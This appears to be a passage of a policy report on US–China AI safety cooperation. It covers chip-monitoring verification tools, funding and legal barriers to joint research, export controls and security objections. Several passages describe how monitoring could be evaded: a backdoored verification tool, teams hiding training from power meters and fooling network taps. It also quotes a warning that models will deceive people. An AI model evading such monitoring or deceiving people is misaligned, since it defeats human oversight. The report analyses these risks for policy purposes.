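The formula for judging a claim also shows how much suspicion of a backdoor would weaken the evidence from a verification tool. If a tool passes 99 per cent of honest developers and 5 per cent of cheats, and American officials initially think a Chinese developer's claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, a pass should raise their estimate to about 95 per cent. But if Chinese engineers built the tool alone, and American officials see a 20 per cent chance that it contains a backdoor that lets every cheat through, they would give a cheat a 24 per cent chance of passing. A pass would then raise their estimate only to about 80 per cent.

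Even if a Chinese tool works as described, American suspicion makes it less useful. Joint design would reduce that suspicion if American engineers could inspect the tool at every stage. China would have the same reason to inspect an American tool. Evaluations have a similar weakness, because neither government can tell from a low score whether the other's testers tried hard enough.

As a practical compromise, each country could develop its own tool, publish the design and invite the other's scientists to attack it. The two countries would then revise their tools and test them on the same equipment. This would fit Sheehan's approach until the final testing, which would require shared rules and probably some joint funding.

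Sheehan accepts that parallel work may not be enough and says the two countries would then need to adapt quickly. That would be difficult for verification, because Harack and colleagues expect the research to take five years. If governments waited for a crisis to begin it, the tools would probably arrive too late. A small joint project on verification could run alongside the parallel work Sheehan proposes, without waiting for trust or a treaty.

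### Keeping safety separate from chip negotiations

Sheehan warns against using the dialogue to bargain over American chip controls. If China offered to do more on safety in return for better chips, he would want the United States to walk away. Safety problems keep changing, so solving them requires sustained effort. A government that agreed to test models only to get chips would have little reason to look hard for unwelcome results.

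The setting of the talks makes this advice hard to follow. Bessent and He Lifeng are handling AI within negotiations where each concession affects others, and Washington announced further chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. The China Daily editorial shows that Chinese commentators already connect the two subjects. Bessent has tried to keep at least one issue separate, saying that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

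Sheehan's objection applies less strongly to verification. A half-hearted tester can miss a dangerous ability, but a properly secured power meter gives the same reading regardless of why its owner accepted it. A deal that allowed more chip sales in return for monitoring might therefore work technically, but only if both sides trusted the meter. It could still be politically unacceptable in Washington.

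The governments could reduce the temptation to bargain over testing exchanges by giving the work to technical bodies. Bessent and He Lifeng would continue to handle trade, while CAISI and a Chinese institution such as CAICT would meet on a fixed schedule to compare methods. Those meetings could continue when the trade talks went badly, if both governments allowed it.

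## Why no joint program has been funded

By 5 December 2026, no government, company or foundation had announced a joint US–China program of AI safety research. A small private grant might exist unannounced, but nothing public comes close to the funds that scientists proposed in Venice.

### What governments and foundations have paid for

The closest thing to a joint program is a set of privately funded dialogues. According to China Focus, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. China Focus also lists Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, among the main funders of unofficial exchanges on AI. The results have been meetings, a glossary and joint statements. IDAIS has held a fifth dialogue, in London, and the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI have co-written policy papers.

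China Focus argues that this work never depended on political sponsors, so it grew while official cooperation collapsed. US–China climate cooperation did depend on them and shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew its support. Private money seems to have kept the AI conversations going, but none of these funders is known to have paid American and Chinese engineers to build a verification tool together.

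The two governments have paid for joint research in another field. In 2009 the US Department of Energy and China's science ministry set up the Clean Energy Research Center. It ran for ten years and involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Its budget for the first five years was \$150 million, half from each country, and American public money went only to American institutions. An AI program could copy this arrangement.

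American philanthropy has also paid for laboratory work in China. In 2016 the Gates Foundation, Tsinghua University and Beijing's city government founded an institute there to develop drugs for diseases that affect poor countries.

Recent American spending on AI in Asia has been part of the competition with China. At a February 2026 meeting of Asia-Pacific economies in southern China, American officials promoted AI exports and a \$20 million AI fund, according to Reuters' *US pushes AI funding, fisheries tech at APEC amid China rivalry* (2026).

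### An imagined verification project

Suppose an American university and a Chinese one want \$10 million over three years to test ways of monitoring AI chips. Each would fit power meters and network taps to its own rack of Nvidia H200s, train small public models, and try to hide some of the training from the other's equipment. They would publish their designs, data and successful attacks.

| Step | American rules | Chinese rules |
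|---|---|---|
| Pay for the work from public research grants | Allowed by some agencies, with conditions; a pending rule would forbid it without special approval | Allowed with the approval of the funder and university |
| Pay for it from an American foundation | Allowed | Allowed if the foundation registers or files the project, or if two universities run it as an academic exchange |
| Share results meant for publication | No licence needed | The university checks the data first; sensitive data needs government clearance |
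| Share a company's secret chip designs, or ship advanced chips | Usually needs a licence | Restricted technologies need a licence |
| Send researchers to the partner's laboratory | Needs a visa, which some Chinese researchers cannot get | Needs the employer's permission; officials have reportedly advised against visiting the United States |

The two universities could probably do most of this project legally if they used private money and published the results. They would have much more trouble using public money, especially on the American side.

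### The science and technology agreement

An American agency that wanted to support a joint project would normally look first to the 1979 US–China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement. It sets general terms for joint work, including how partners handle data and inventions. About 30 protocols between agencies and 40 further agreements fall under it, but it provides no money and does not require anyone to start a project.

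The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The Biden administration extended it twice, for six months each time, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a new five-year version that December. The new version covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, 2024). The United States asked for the narrower scope, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

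This exclusion would still apply if the project were called "safety research", because the White House's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes, under AI, methods for assessing AI systems and making them safer. An agency might argue that the mathematics of random inspections is basic research, but that argument would be harder to make for a working network tap.

Despite the exclusion, universities can still cooperate outside the agreement, but they would have to negotiate their own terms on ownership. The agreement's terms may be weaker than they look in any case. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) points out that the English text makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese text uses a word for a lower kind of rule in place of "regulations". Minor Chinese rules might therefore override the provisions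 on who owns the technology.

The agreement was still in place in 2026. In May, CGTN (2026) presented it as part of more selective cooperation focused on non-sensitive research, academic exchange and global problems.

### Conditions on American public money

The strictest existing limit is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to annual spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their funds to plan or carry out any bilateral program with China unless Congress specifically authorises it. OSTP, which also runs the American side of the science and technology agreement, would normally lead a joint program.

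The amendment might also affect AI testing, because three senior CAISI officials may soon report to the president's science adviser, who heads OSTP. If OSTP paid for their work, they might need an exception before coordinating tests with Chinese officials.

Other agencies can still support research with Chinese partners. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, they may not fund anyone who belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", and applicants must disclose their foreign posts and funding. An American professor paid to set up a laboratory in China could lose federal support, but the ban would not cover one who only writes papers with Chinese colleagues.

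A pending rule would go much further. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed banning the use of federal awards for collaboration with certain foreign countries and organisations (OMB, 2026). The ban would cover any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a foreign adversary, a category that includes China (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework*, 2026).

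For the imagined project, the American university could not use a federal grant to pay for a researcher's time, a flight to Beijing or the project's share of the electricity bill. Moving the work to Singapore would not help, because the ban covers multilateral projects, unlike the Wolf Amendment, which covers only bilateral ones. An agency head could approve an exception after finding that the project was in the national interest and posed no risk to national security.

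The proposed ban would still let universities collaborate using non-federal money, according to OMB. It applies to grants and similar awards but not to an agency's own operating budget, so CAISI staff could also compare testing methods with Chinese officials.

The rule was not in force on 5 December. OMB had wanted it to start in October, but a stopgap funding law delayed it. The public sent in nearly half a million comments, and the Washington Post found that about 88 per cent of a sample of 50,000 were negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). That figure is a poor measure of opinion on the China restrictions, because the rule would also give political appointees more power over every kind of research grant.

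Congress's delay of the OMB rule ends on 11 December. A campaign page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warns that none of the funding bills then under discussion would extend it. *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) reports that some agencies have already put parts of the rule into their own policies, including new limits on international collaboration. The National Science Foundation has softened some of its changes.

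A separate bill, introduced in Congress in May, would stop researchers from using federal funds to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The ban would extend to co-authored papers, shared data and joint supervision of students. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, describes a broader ban in what is apparently the same bill, under which researchers could not work with a listed institution at all while they held a federal grant, even if a foundation paid for the project.

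### Export controls and published research

American export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows a Chinese visitor a controlled chip design, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China, and the engineer's employer may need a licence from the Commerce Department.

Most university science is exempt from these controls as fundamental research. The exemption covers work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, provided they have not agreed to keep them secret for commercial or national security reasons. The imagined project was designed to qualify, because the two teams intend to publish all their meter readings, software and sampling methods and could therefore discuss them freely.

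The exemption does not cover physical equipment. An American university that shipped its H200s to Beijing would need a licence, so the Chinese team would have to buy its own chips under the existing sales approvals. The exemption also would not cover unpublished design details that Nvidia supplied in confidence, which makes power meters and network taps easier to work on jointly than verification features built into the chip.

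Security flaws are a harder case. If the Chinese team found a way to fool the American network tap, both universities might agree to keep it secret so that nobody could exploit it. The finding might then lose the exemption, because the teams would no longer intend to publish it. They might still not need a licence, since many ordinary technologies are only lightly controlled, but a university lawyer would have to check. The teams would do better to agree on a publication date before they start.

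The proposed grant rule could weaken the exemption. According to Zhang, the American campaign group Stand Up for Science argues that research would no longer count as fundamental if its federal funding limited foreign collaboration. If so, laboratories might need licences for work they now share freely, including with allies. This argument is disputable, because the rule would restrict how universities spend money, not what they publish.

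Export controls also limit work with some Chinese partners. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence. In 2025 it added Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which IAPS had recommended as a possible counterpart for the American testing agency. An American may still write an open paper with someone at a listed organisation, but providing equipment or unpublished technical help can require a licence, and many universities avoid listed partners altogether.

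Export rules also complicate testing on Chinese chips. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world might violate American export rules. If a joint team wanted to reassure both governments by testing American and Chinese hardware side by side, it would need to settle this with the department first.

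Visa restrictions apply to individual researchers. A proclamation that President Trump signed in 2020, and President Biden left in force, bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support merging China's civilian and military technology. The ban covers past ties as well as current ones, so consular officers could refuse one member of a Tsinghua team and admit the rest. Meeting in Singapore would avoid the problem, except for work that requires access to the American rack.

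### Chinese rules on data, secrets and travel

China's main legal restrictions concern data. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and its supporting rules, an organisation needs clearance from the internet regulator before it sends "important data" abroad. The term covers data that could harm national security, the economy or public health if it leaked. Rules issued in 2024 relaxed the procedure for academic cooperation that involves no important data or personal information.

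Power readings from a university's own server rack should qualify for the easier treatment. Readings from a commercial data centre might not, because they could show how much computing power a leading Chinese company has. The project could therefore begin in university laboratories but might need government approval before testing its tools in realistic conditions.

Publicly funded researchers in China must also give their data to their institution before submitting to a foreign journal, which delays publication but does not prevent it. A revised secrecy law that took effect in 2024 is harder to plan around. It protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could still do harm if leaked, and researchers may not know in advance what officials will put in this category. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people consider China a restrictive and potentially risky place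 for cross-border research.

Chinese law also makes it harder for American foundations to fund joint research. Since 2017, foreign nonprofits have had to either register with the Chinese police and find an official sponsor, or file each temporary project through a Chinese partner. Exchanges between universities fall under separate, usually easier rules, so a foundation would do better to give its money to the American university and let the Chinese university find its own funding.

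In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, reportedly because they worried that travellers might reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. This seems to have been advice, not a general ban, and employees of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei still contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2026. But Beijing has the most reason to keep home the researchers who know the most about advanced models.

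### Copied models and restricted chips

American officials accuse Chinese companies of building their models partly by copying American ones. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer sends an existing model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The American government accused six companies in September.

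A week before the September summit, ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that Washington had called the efforts "aggressive, malicious" and that Beijing had responded by accusing the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies and create a "monopoly of the AI industry".

The dispute makes joint evaluation particularly difficult. Safety testers send a model thousands of questions and save the answers, as do people trying to copy it, so a company may struggle to tell which of the two a Chinese team is doing. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China. They could make an exception for an approved laboratory, but they would have to trust it not to pass the answers on. The imagined verification project would avoid this difficulty by using public models.

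American chip restrictions are China's main grievance. A new US rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the fragile US–China détente.

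The rule could also complicate research in a neutral country. Two university racks would probably be too small to be affected, but an international cluster in Singapore, of the kind Bucknall and colleagues discuss, might need a US licence if Chinese companies used much of its capacity. The operator would then depend on continued US approval, which would make the cluster seem less neutral to China.

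Each government has reasons to see the other as the danger. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation leading in AI "wins" and that regulation would help China overtake the United States. In his September essay, Amodei asked for both chip controls and Chinese cooperation on a global slowdown, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". American officials who fund joint research risk being accused of helping a competitor, and Chinese officials who take part may appear to accept American containment.

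Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks Trump and Xi could ease this pressure simply by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The two leaders have since gone slightly further by setting up official talks. But they still depend on agencies with different aims to carry out what they agree. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further work, support from the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". It says distrust is fundamental, but that fragmented bureaucracies are why even moments of political will may lead to nothing. The problem is worse in Washington, where each new administration replaces many senior officials.

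### The security case against joint work

The best argument against a joint program is that the Chinese government can obtain whatever Chinese scientists learn from American partners, while the United States cannot be sure of getting anything back when it matters. A 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, so even honest scientists could be made to share what they learn.

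Critics of the US–China science and technology agreement have evidence that China does not always share research materials and data. According to the Congressional Research Service, China has reportedly withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. These cases are more worrying for AI safety than ordinary theft because they concern information about a shared danger. Chinese officials might also withhold a laboratory's discovery that one of its models had escaped control.

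Critics also believe that China has gained more from past cooperation. In 2017 American patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents linked to projects under the agreement, which China had commercialised without benefit to American companies. Some American firms complained that the Clean Energy Research Center had helped Chinese electric vehicle makers compete with them. Student exchange is also lopsided, with about 124,000 Chinese graduate students in the United States in 2023 and a reported 469 American students in China. The Cox Report still adds to the critics' suspicion.

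Supporters can answer some of these objections through the design of the project. If the teams published everything, Chinese intelligence would gain little by questioning the Chinese team, except for practical know-how that never reaches a paper. An open licence agreed at the start would reduce the value of any later patent. Withheld data would do less damage than it did in virus research, because each team would collect readings from its own equipment and could stop if the other failed to publish.

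China's progress has also changed the balance of benefits. China lagged far behind in science when the two countries signed their first agreement in 1979, but by 2021 it spent more on research than any country except the United States. Supporters of the agreement therefore say American researchers now have more to learn from China. Sceptics reply that a stronger China can more easily shut Americans out once it no longer needs them.

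Other advocates defend contact as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that Washington can learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and where it succeeds or fails (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to keep their best engineers away from the talks.

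Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a case that both governments could accept. Like Castro and Dong, he thinks the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust, and he adds that neither would have to compromise its national interests (quoted in China Daily, 2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) adds evidence that Chinese concern is real. It quotes Andrew Yao, a leader of CnAISDA, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Yao's views make him a credible research partner, but they do not show what China's security services would do with the results of joint research.

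There are strong security reasons not to share elicitation methods, secret chip designs or unreleased models, but much weaker ones to stop two universities from testing power meters in public. The proposed grant rule would treat these projects alike because it sorts them by the partner's country and leaves other differences to case-by-case exceptions. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official now at Stand Up for Science, told Zhang that universities would probably seek an exception only when absolutely necessary. His group opposes the rule, but scientists have described the same effect at NASA, where the trouble of getting an exception discourages managers from proposing projects with China.

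### What puts off private funders and universities

The US government has not funded a joint program largely because its agencies lack permission to do so. Foundations have not funded one either, although they may legally pay for published research on public models.

One obstacle is that they need a willing university. Suppose the American half of the project is worth \$5 million, and the university receives \$500 million a year in federal research money. If a political dispute froze a quarter of that money for a year, the university would lose \$125 million. The risk at which the expected loss equals the whole grant is:

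5 ÷ 125 = 4 per cent

In practice, the university would tolerate less risk, because it has to spend the grant on the project. An administrator who sees even a 1 or 2 per cent chance of such a dispute may sensibly decline, although no law requires it.

Universities have given up Chinese partnerships under this kind of pressure. In January 2025, the University of Michigan ended a joint institute it had run with Shanghai Jiao Tong University for nearly two decades, after John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged it to do so. Moolenaar also introduced the bill on federal grant holders.

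Researchers remember the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors charged several academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and a number of the cases collapsed. Many scientists of Chinese descent concluded that a legitimate collaboration could bring them under investigation. Their reluctance is especially damaging because they often have the language skills and contacts that a joint project needs. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) describes political friction that may be undoing decades of shared research.

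Companies have less to gain than universities. An American developer that helped a Chinese team would invite questions from Congress, while its competitors would get the same published tool for free. A Chinese company would worry about disclosing data and depending on American equipment that the US government could later restrict. Companies might still lend engineers or sell chips to the project, but they are unlikely to start it.

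Foundations also have to consider whether anyone would use the result. According to China Focus, the foundations behind the AI dialogues support different experts from those at the security think tanks that brief Congress, many of which rely on government contracts and defence-linked donors. A good verification tool could therefore go unused because its makers do not know the officials who would have to adopt it. Inviting sceptical security experts to try to break the tool would cost little and might give them more confidence in it.

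A foundation could lower the legal risk by buying the American rack itself and paying the project's full share of university overheads, so that no federal money supported the work. It could also hire only researchers without federal grants, which would protect the project even if Congress passed the stricter version of Moolenaar's bill. But that would exclude many of the best-qualified researchers at American universities.
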